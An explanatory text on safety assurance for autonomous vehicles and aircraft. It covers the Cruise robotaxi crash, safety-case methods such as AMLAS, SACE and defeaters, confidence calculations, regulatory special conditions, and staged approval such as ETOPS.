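A monitor can also check the planner's data for signs of trouble. In the Tempe crash, a rule that slowed the car whenever the software kept reclassifying an object ahead could have helped, even though it relied on the same flawed perception. Such a rule would not help if the software never detected the person.

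### The Cruise crash

Even a good monitor needs a safe fallback to switch to. For driverless cars, this is usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, which brings the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, this condition is a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

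On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman could meet, but the taxi's software doesn't consider a collision between them |
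| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
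| 8.8 | It stops for good, with the woman underneath |

The taxi braked because its software had detected that something occupied the space ahead, not because it was still tracking a pedestrian. This crude check worked, but so late that the taxi still hit her, which it would not have done if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

The taxi's worst decision came after it first stopped, with a person beneath it. The safest action was to stay still, but one-twentieth of a second after stopping it began its minimal-risk manoeuvre and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

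Exponent, the engineering consultancy that wrote the technical report, identified three mistakes behind the manoeuvre, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, wrongly recorded the collision as a side impact, and misjudged the car's own position. Leaving the traffic lane might have been reasonable after a glancing blow to the side. One of the taxi's side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

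Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the manoeuvre, like Uber's braking delay, was a functional insufficiency.

The crash exposes a weakness in relying on a trusted fallback. Braking to a stop requires little information about the surroundings, so engineers can verify it fairly thoroughly. To pull over, the car must keep driving and correctly detect where the kerb is, what is beside the car and whether anyone is underneath it. This kind of fallback depends on accurate information about the situation when that information is most likely to be wrong.

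A second simple check limited the harm. The woman's trapped body resisted the taxi's movement, one front wheel spun, and the software responded to the slip by gradually stopping the taxi. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Cruise had reason to move its taxis out of the way quickly, as stranded ones had blocked traffic and interfered with emergency services. But its remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that it had hit someone, though by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before moving, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting could have avoided the dragging entirely. Blocking a lane for a few seconds seems acceptable after a collision with a pedestrian.

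The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the other investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. According to that report, the crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's vehicles. The company therefore had no earlier case of its own from which to learn how the manoeuvre would work with a person under the car.

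## How is a safety case argued when evidence is thin?

Road records, tests, proofs and backup controllers each support only part of the claim that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe. In a safety case, the developer explains in writing how they combine to support the whole claim, so that a reviewer can see which steps of the argument rest on evidence and which rest on assumptions, as many do when a component is novel.

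### A small case for a pedestrian detector

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from one requirement, that a self-driving car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of York, limited the operational design domain to British roads in daylight, then derived requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it in at least four out of five video frames, and locate each person to within 50 cm.

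A simple safety case based on those requirements could look like this:

| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight on British roads, the detector finds people at crossings well enough for the car to stop | The four sub-claims |
| Sub-claim 1 | The requirements are strict enough | Braking calculations and expert review |
| Sub-claim 2 | The images represent the roads and people the car will meet | Comparison of the images with the ODD |
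| Sub-claim 3 | The trained detector meets the requirements on new images | Test results |
| Sub-claim 4 | It still meets them once installed | Tests in the car |
| Assumption | People cross only at crossings | None |

Gauerhof and colleagues made the last assumption to keep the example simple. The Tempe crash shows how dangerous that assumption would be on a real road. A reviewer can object to it because it is written down.

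The first sub-claim also needs a closer look. According to Gauerhof and colleagues, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop comfortably if it slows by about 20 km/h each second. But braking at that rate takes only 25 metres. The car would cover the other 25 metres in a second and a half, which may be an allowance for reaction time, but a reviewer would want that stated.

For the second sub-claim, the researchers checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. The resolution and position of its cameras were close enough to those of the planned car. But the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, and they showed no fog and no one who was running, had a disability or was carrying an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres.

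The test results did not support the third sub-claim either. Averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, the detector missed 29% of people more than 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels, but only 8% of unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels. People look smaller the farther away they are, and the car has to decide whether to stop while they are still far away.

The case therefore fails, but the developers learn that they need to collect the missing images of British crossings and umbrellas next. They could not have learned this from an average accuracy score.

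### AMLAS for the learned component

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building such a case for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the component, the system around it and the operating environment, and identifies the safety requirements that apply to the component.
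2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into properties it can measure on a trained network.
3. **Data.** It checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** It trains the network and justifies its choices.
5. **Verification.** It tests the network on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the network and tests it as part of the whole system.

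At each stage, the team also fills in an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the team's claims and evidence. It draws the patterns in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence, with assumptions attached where they apply.

The intent of a requirement can easily be lost in the second stage, and the second of the 4+1 principles addresses this danger. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector. It must detect a sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, locate the sign to within 1.2 metres, and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The team turns these requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must also reach this target in heavy rain,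 in fog, and with half the sign hidden.

As with the weather tests, this summary score can hide misses. A detector could score 0.90 and still miss signs in more than 5% of frames at the threshold the car uses. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team has to show that a detector that meets the target also meets the three original requirements. The limit on false alarms also depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false sign in 1% of frames would appear about every three seconds, so the program that acts on the detections has to ignore brief ones.

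AMLAS mainly covers networks that developers train on labelled examples before release. Paterson and colleagues say generative models are not their primary concern, so the method suits a pedestrian detector better than a vision-language-action model that drives the whole car.

### SACE for the whole system

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole taxi as given. A companion method, SACE, helps the team derive them. York published SACE in 2022 and issued version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly changing the verification stage.

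*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the main claim into two parts. The taxi must be sufficiently safe within its defined operating context, and it must remain sufficiently safe when it is outside that context. To support the first part, the team has to describe the context, identify the hazardous scenarios, and define a "safe operating concept", which is the set of requirements and limits that keep the risk from those scenarios acceptable. One limit might be a lower top speed in heavy rain.

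The second part would apply to a taxi that comes to a flooded road. The team has to show that the taxi recognises the boundary of its operating context, handles the transition safely, and has a strategy for keeping risk low once it is outside that context. In San Antonio, Waymo's taxi detected water it might not be able to cross but kept going, so evidence about detection alone would not have been enough.

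SACE also marks points in the argument where the team must justify its confidence separately, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. Nobody can prove that this list is complete for a novel technology, but the team can describe how it searched for scenarios and who took part, and a reviewer can judge whether the search was thorough.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". SACE covers only work done before the system enters service, so it needs to be combined with monitoring during service.

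### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

The safety standard UL 4600 first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case for the complete product, including its maintenance and its interaction with people, but it does not set a pass mark or prescribe a technology.

The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to claims in the case. Suppose a developer claims that the taxi's detector loses track of a nearby pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 km. If the fleet's data show a higher rate, the claim is false, and the developer has to revise the case even if nobody has been hurt. These indicators are especially useful for a novel technology because the developer can correct a wrong assumption before it causes an accident.

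ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring for learned components, and it calls for an assurance argument that links them. None of the three documents specifies how many test images are enough for a pedestrian detector, so assessors still have to judge that.

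### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Here are some that a reviewer could raise against the claim that the detector meets its requirements:

- The detector missed a wheelchair user in a recent street recording, which directly contradicts the claim.
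- Some test images have the wrong labels, so the measured result may be wrong.
- The labels are correct, but the images come from another city, so the result may not apply here.

The team investigates each defeater. If it is right, the team must change the detector, narrow the claim or find better evidence. The team keeps a wrong defeater in the case, along with the reason it is wrong, for later reviewers. The team may also accept a small remaining doubt if it explains why the doubt is unlikely to matter.

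This could have helped with the Boeing 787 battery and its single nail test. An obvious defeater would have been that the test battery was cooler than a battery in service may be and was not electrically grounded. Answering it would have required another test.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the team to be confident that no further information would change its conclusion. This is very hard with a novel technology, because the safety case may have defeaters that nobody has thought of.

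Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a related way for the company to check its own safety case. Reviewers assess from the top down whether the argument is sound and the release criteria are sufficient, and from the bottom up whether each piece of evidence is credible, such as whether the simulator behind a result matches reality. The paper explains the method but does not include the full safety case, so outsiders cannot tell from it how strictly Waymo judges its own evidence.

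### How 99.5% can fall short of 98%

Some researchers try to quantify the doubts that defeaters raise. Suppose a pedestrian detector must have a recall of at least 98%, where recall is the share of people present that it finds. In tests, it finds 39,800 of 40,000 people, a recall of 99.5%. However, the team finds three mistakes in a check of 1,000 labels and doubts that the images fully represent the streets where the taxi will drive.

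Herd and Burton, two researchers who worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, use a method called subjective logic to calculate how much such doubts weaken a test result. It describes the support for a statement as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. For r successes and s failures:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

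The team can use these formulas for the test results and the labels, but it has no count for representativeness, so someone has to judge it. In this example, the team sets belief at 0.99 and uncertainty at 0.01.

| Statement | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds a person, from the raw tests | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 |
| A label is correct | 0.9950 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
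| The images are representative | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| The detector finds a person, after adjustment | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 |

To get the last row, the team multiplies its belief in the labels by its belief in the images, which gives about 0.985. It multiplies the belief and disbelief from the raw tests by this number, and whatever is left over becomes uncertainty. Finally, it counts half of the uncertainty in the detector's favour:

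adjusted recall = 0.9801 + 0.0150 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.9876

The adjusted recall of 98.76% is still above the 98% target, but the possible range is much wider because the evidence is now equivalent to about 130 tests instead of 40,000. The team can say with 95% confidence only that the recall is above about 97%, so it has not shown that the detector meets the target. The raw tests alone would have put the recall above 99.4%.

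The outcome depends heavily on the team's 0.99 belief that the images are representative, which nobody measured. If the team were certain, the lower limit would be about 98.4% and the detector would pass. If it lowered its belief to 0.95, even the adjusted recall would be only 96.8%. Counting half of the uncertainty in the detector's favour is also a choice. Conservative Bayesian inference would instead look for the worst case consistent with the team's beliefs.

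The calculation is most useful for finding weak points. It shows that another 40,000 similar images would hardly help, and that the team should instead find out how well the images match the taxi's streets. In experiments, Herd and Burton found that single figures for common metrics tended to overestimate model performance.

Even a large number of tests leaves room for such judgements. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same formulas to a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The calculated uncertainty was only 0.0008, so the researchers added more to allow for what they did not know about the quality of the data. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd themselves warn that calculating confidence in a whole argument depends on reliable confidence values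 for its parts, and that these values are uncertain and partly subjective.

### The Nimrod review and other criticisms

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot duct. The safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had already prepared for the aircraft should have identified this danger.

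Haddon-Cave found the Nimrod safety case full of errors. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open. The engineers could have found the fire risk with existing knowledge by looking properly for places where fuel could reach hot metal.

Engineers who have spent years building a new driverless taxi may want to believe that it is safe, even without a 30-year record to make them complacent. Nancy Leveson, who led the development of STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She would rather have them look for ways the system could be unsafe.

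Defeaters partly address this criticism because the team must record objections. But a team could list only objections that it can easily refute, so outsiders should be able to add their own. Outside review can also fail. In the Nimrod project, Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for supporting the safety case without checking it properly.

Numbers can make a weak argument look more precise than it is. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They found that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the method in an experiment or against past cases. They also showed that the methods could give implausible answers, and recommended further validation before anyone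 relied on them to approve a critical system. The same caution applies to the 98.76% above.

Another problem arises when engineers write the safety case after fixing the design. By then, admitting a serious flaw could mean an expensive redesign, so they have a strong reason to explain the flaw away. The safety researcher Tim Kelly called the result an "apologetic" safety case in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues addresses this by having the team build the case alongside the component and return to earlier stages when tests reveal a problem. If Gauerhof and colleagues had written their requirements before the JAAD videos were filmed, for example, the videos could have included British crossings. Managers may still not act on what the team finds, but changes cost less at an early stage.

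Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with people who knew the aircraft doing more of the work. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for risks.

### Do safety cases improve decisions?

Evidence that safety cases work is limited. For NASA's *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They found several claimed benefits, along with counter-evidence and caveats. Practitioners' experience is worth taking seriously, but it can't show whether the same people would have made worse decisions without a safety case.

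Accident rates are unlikely to show whether safety cases improve safety, because serious accidents are rare in the industries that use them and a company that writes a careful case may be careful in other ways too. Researchers could more easily test whether the argument in a safety case helps assessors find flaws. They could give one group the full case and another group the same evidence without the argument, then compare how many planted flaws each group finds. Nobody seems to have published a large experiment of this kind on autonomous systems.

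Gauerhof and colleagues' example shows that a structured case can reveal missing evidence. But a competent team might have found the same gaps without one, and a company under pressure to release a product might not have waited for better data.

### Safety cases for AI systems without precedents

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers systems with even fewer precedents than a pedestrian detector, such as agents built on large language models. Traditional safety cases usually start with a specification and known ways the system can fail. Developers discover some of these newer systems' abilities only after training, so they have to add claims and evidence as tests reveal new behaviour.

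The researchers propose reusable templates for such cases and illustrate them with software that helps a government evaluate tenders. Templates can help a team remember what it needs to argue, but the team still has to produce evidence for its own system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

When there is no agreed correct answer to test against, developers often compare the new system with the people or software it would replace. Lee and colleagues point out that the older system may never have been formally certified. This matters less for a self-driving taxi, because researchers can count human drivers' crashes. But if nobody knows how often officials choose the wrong tender, showing that software does no worse than they do is weak evidence that it is good enough.

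The company responsible for an AI system may also lack control over the model inside it. If a supplier changes the model, the tests in the safety case may apply to a version no longer in use. Waymo knows when it releases new driving software, but a company that rents a model may learn of a change only when its system starts behaving differently.

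## How is a novel technology approved and released into service in stages?

A regulator needs requirements to judge a safety case against. For a novel technology, the existing requirements may be missing or may have been written for a different kind of machine. Aviation regulators write extra requirements for a single product, while DNV has the developer propose them. US road regulators mostly let a car onto the road and act if it proves defective.

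### Special conditions for an electric engine

US rules for aircraft engines, known as Part 33, date back to 1965 and were written for engines that burn fuel. On 3 May 2024, ZeroAvia, a company developing hydrogen-electric propulsion, applied to certify the ZA601, which instead turns a propeller with an electric motor, a controller and high-voltage wiring. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) explains how the US regulator dealt with what Part 33 didn't cover.

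An applicant and the FAA first agree which rules apply, in a document called a G-1 issue paper. AVweb's *FAA Establishes Certification Basis For Electra EL9* describes this step for another unusual aircraft, a nine-seater with eight electric motors along its wing. The agreement took seven months and settled what the company must show. The next stage, G-2, covers how the company will show this. If the existing rules have no adequate standard for a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions, which add to the requirements for that product. According to CAPA's *FAA publishes special conditions for ZeroAvia electric engine* (2026), ZeroAvia had agreed a G-1 paper and a separate paper on special conditions before the FAA published the conditions.

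The FAA wrote 33 conditions for the ZA601. It drew on a 2018 industry standard for electric propulsion, its earlier special conditions for magniX's electric engines, and information about ZeroAvia's design. Four of the subjects in the ZA601 conditions show why the old rules did not fit.

| Subject | Rules for fuel-burning engines | Conditions for the ZA601 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Protect the engine and nearby parts against fire | Also protect wiring against arc faults, electrical discharges that can start a fire |
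| Total loss of power | Counts as a minor event for a turbine engine | The severity depends on the aircraft |
| Birds, ice, rain and hail | Tests assume an inlet duct that draws in air | The engine has no such duct, but must not lose an unacceptable amount of power |
| Inspection after tests | Engineers take the engine apart | If that would destroy a part, the tests determine when to inspect or replace it |

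The condition on power loss came from operating records of small, non-electric single-engine aircraft, which had shown that losing all power can be more dangerous than the turbine rule assumes.

The FAA published its proposal on 8 January 2026 and invited comments until 9 February. It received none, adopted the conditions as proposed, and put them into effect on 18 March without the usual 30-day wait because certification was "imminent". In November, AIN's *ZeroAvia Maps Path to Hydrogen Fuel Cell Production* (2026) reported that ZeroAvia's new chief executive had given no update on certifying the full powertrain, which combines the motor with a fuel cell system. The company had laid off about half its staff early in the year. Its test aircraft had made 12 flights with the powertrain before the company paused testing in 2024.

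The conditions are meant to make electric engines as safe as existing ones, but nobody can measure whether they do until electric engines have flown for many hours. The conditions also leave much to the FAA's judgement. The endurance test, for example, must be "acceptable to the Administrator". This lets the FAA avoid specifying a test that may suit the technology badly, but outsiders cannot tell from the published text how demanding the test will be. Special conditions also depend on what their writers and the applicant understand about a hazard, and those for the Boeing 787's batteries did not prevent the failures of 2013.

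Special conditions cover one model and any later version with the same feature. When the FAA has issued similar ones often enough, it can turn them into ordinary rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to do this for some features of large aircraft. The FAA expects the change to save time and money. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill intended to speed up decisions, which would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. Frequent use is a good reason to standardise a condition, but regulators can confirm that it was strict enough only from the service record of the resulting aircraft.

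### Technology qualification at sea

DNV's qualification process starts from what the developer wants the technology to do. Suppose a developer wants to replace the lookout on a small ferry with cameras and a learned detector. Under DNV-RP-A203, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. **Qualification basis.** The developer states what the system must do, in which conditions and how reliably. For example, it must detect a five-metre wooden boat one nautical mile away, in daylight and waves of up to two metres, in 99% of encounters.
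2. **Technology assessment.** Engineers divide the system into parts and use DNV's matrix to find the ones that need qualification.
3. **Threat assessment.** They look for ways each of those parts could fail to meet the basis, and rank them by likelihood and consequence. Low sun on the water might be one.
4. **Qualification plan.** They choose analyses and tests that address each important threat.
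5. **Execution.** They carry out the plan and record the results.
6. **Performance assessment.** They compare the evidence with the qualification basis, including the uncertainty that remains.

By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300 representative encounters without a miss to show a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. If the detector misses two, she needs about 630. If it does badly in low sun, she can improve it and repeat the relevant steps, or narrow the basis to exclude low sun.

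Narrowing the basis is legitimate, but the ferry's operator then has to keep the ferry in port when the sun is low or have a safe plan for a crossing that runs late. Like any hazard analysis, the threat assessment can also miss dangers, and the qualification plan will then include no tests for them.

DNV also has "AROS" class notations, which are labels on a ship's certificate, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. They took effect in January 2025. They cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety separately, and distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. A ship can therefore have supervised autonomy for navigation while engineers aboard still run the engine room. Owners can introduce remote control or autonomy one function at a time, and an assessor can see which decisions people still make.

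The decision to let a ship sail without a crew belongs mainly to the country where it is registered, and a class notation alone isn't enough. International conventions largely assume that people are aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been developing a code for crewless ships, to be introduced in stages. Its 2025 timetable scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026, followed by a phase for gathering experience to inform a mandatory code, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

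### Permits, self-certification and approval on the road

In the United States, a car maker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve them before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. None specifies how well an automated system must drive.

States decide who may use their roads. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and the state's utilities regulator issues permits for carrying passengers. The deployment permit covers a stated ODD, so the department can bar operation in part of it, as it did with freeways, and still allow operation in the rest.

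European regimes rely more on approval before release:

| Regime | Before public use | After release |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The maker certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | The state grants permits in stages | The state can restrict or suspend a permit |
| Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving | A named company remains responsible, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents |
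| EU, under a 2022 regulation | An approval authority assesses the automated driving system | The maker reports on safety in service, and the authority can withdraw approval |

The British Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than beating the average driver. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The EU's 2022 regulation initially limited each vehicle type to 1,500 vehicles per year to keep early exposure small.

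UN rules, which many countries outside the US apply, have also widened gradually. The regulation on automated lane keeping first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on motorways, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving more generally and put it forward for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring in service.

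Prior approval can keep a dangerous car off public roads, but the approval authority has to decide when the least evidence is available. A recall can be based on real events, by which time people on the road have already been exposed to the danger. Frequent software releases make both less effective, because an approval authority would have to reassess every important update and a recall may fix a version that the company has already replaced. California's arrangement looks better suited to a changing product because the regulator decides repeatedly, with more evidence each time, although it still depends on the company to report what happened.

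### Learned components in aircraft

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for a frozen network. They require an applicant to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the risk from failures is acceptable, whatever technology it uses. For systems that keep learning in flight, the FAA thinks new regulations may be necessary and treats the question as a research topic.

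The harder problem is how an applicant would show these things. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning, says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". For now, the agency agrees on methods with each company in issue papers for individual projects. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject on 28 September 2026.

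An industry standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning should eventually help. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

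The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels by the role that people keep:

- At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- At level 1, it assists a person.
- At level 2, it acts automatically under human oversight.
- At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

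EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A concept paper from June 2026 proposes extending EASA's guidance to level 3 and reinforcement learning.

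EASA also requires more evidence the more people rely on the output. If an engineer fully and independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. But EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and the operator's role in the Tempe crash supports this.

The two agencies could learn from each other. General rules written early may suit the wrong technology, while methods agreed project by project fit the product but are harder for other companies to learn from. To make this easier, the FAA holds open technical meetings where companies can share lessons.

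### Starting where a failure does little harm

The FAA wants to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects before allowing it in more critical roles on airliners. The AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, also recommends starting with lower-risk uses.

Crop spraying shows why approval in stages can work. A spraying drone carries nobody and flies low over fields with few people in them. Farmers in Japan had used Yamaha's small uncrewed helicopters for decades before the FAA allowed one to spray crops commercially in the US in 2015, under an exemption with operating limits. In 2024, the FAA allowed the manufacturer Hylio to use one pilot to fly up to three heavy spraying drones at once.

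Suppose a drone goes out of control and crashes once in 1,000 hours (all the numbers here are invented). Over a field, one crash in 10,000 hits somebody, so the drone injures someone once in 10 million hours. Over a town, one crash in 50 might hit somebody, so the same drone would injure someone once in 50,000 hours, 200 times as often.

A simple boundary can support most of the safety case for flying over the field. If an independent device cuts the engine before the drone leaves the area, engineers have to verify that device thoroughly but can accept more doubt about the spraying software. The drone still has to fall inside the boundary, so they need to allow for its speed and the wind.

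A low-risk use builds experience with the parts of the problem that it shares with the riskier use. How often the drone loses control on flights over the field is useful evidence for flights over the town if the wind, radio interference and workload are similar. But the drone will have encountered few people over the field, so 100,000 safe hours there would provide almost no evidence of how well its software avoids them.

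A driverless taxi developer might begin with a safety driver on slow streets in dry daylight, then remove the driver, add rain and night, and finally add faster roads. Each change should have its own entry conditions. Before adding night driving, for example, the developer could run the software in shadow mode after dark, check its detections, and require an explanation for every serious incident from the earlier stage.

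She also needs to decide in advance what would make her withdraw the taxis, because the company may be tempted to explain away an incident after it happens. Suppose she claims that a taxi runs a red light no more than once in 100,000 miles, and the fleet does so three times in its first 50,000. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more in that distance would be only about 1.4%, so she could set a rule to suspend the service at that point. A single unexplained crash that injures someone should be enough to suspend it, because waiting for a third would be indefensible.

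### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

Airlines extended twin-engine flights in stages over more than half a century. In 1953, US rules required such aircraft to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and a second failure over the ocean would probably have been fatal. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and the FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2014, EASA approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes.

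Regulators based each extension on how often engines shut down in flight. The last column below is the chance that the remaining engine would also shut down during a full-length diversion, if shutdowns are independent. The bottom row uses 330 minutes as an example.

| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Chance that the second engine shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
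| 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | About 1 in 18,000 |

The permitted time nearly tripled, but the chance of a second shutdown fell because the engines had to become more reliable.

This approach worked well partly because single shutdowns are frequent enough to count. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA normally expected at least 250,000 engine hours of experience across the world's fleet. At the shutdown rate required for 120-minute approval, that many hours would produce about 12 shutdowns. Double failures would have been too rare to count, because at the same rate a twin-engine aircraft that was always two hours from an airport would have one about every 100 million hours.

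The calculation does not hold if both engines fail for the same reason. In 1983, mechanics left out oil seals on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines aircraft. All three lost their oil, and the crew landed only because they restarted one. The rules for long twin-engine flights therefore limit when the same person can do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

Under the 1988 guidance, airlines also needed experience, normally 12 months operating an aircraft before flying it up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that limit before going to 180. The rules also require an airline to investigate and report to the FAA if its engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds a set limit.

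Regulators have let strong test evidence replace some of these stages. The Boeing 777 received approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995, after extra testing that included 1,000 flight cycles. But its engines were turbines, and engineers had decades of experience with how turbines fail. The developer of an autonomous taxi would find it hard to replace stages with testing in the same way. The developer may also lack a warning event as useful as an engine shutdown, because a learned detector can fail to detect a person without any earlier near miss.

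### How far one safe stage supports the next

*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, expresses the logic of staged release mathematically. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to assess how likely the taxi is to get through the next stage without an accident, a more modest question than whether it meets its target over its whole life.

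In the simplest version, an assessor has a prior confidence θ that the taxi is so safe that it will practically never cause a serious accident. If it isn't, it has some unknown accident rate λ per mile. After n miles without an accident, the chance of at least one in the next m miles is

risk = (1 − θ)e^(−λn)(1 − e^(−λm)) ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)]

The sceptic now chooses the λ that makes this risk highest, which is an intermediate rate. A taxi with a very high rate would almost certainly have had an accident already, and one with a very low rate would probably also get through the next stage without one. If the next stage is as long as the record so far and θ is 90%, the worst case is a taxi that has an accident about once in 1.4n miles.

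Working out the worst case for different values gives these limits on the risk of an accident during the next stage:

| Prior confidence | Next stage a tenth as long as the record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 17% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.7% |

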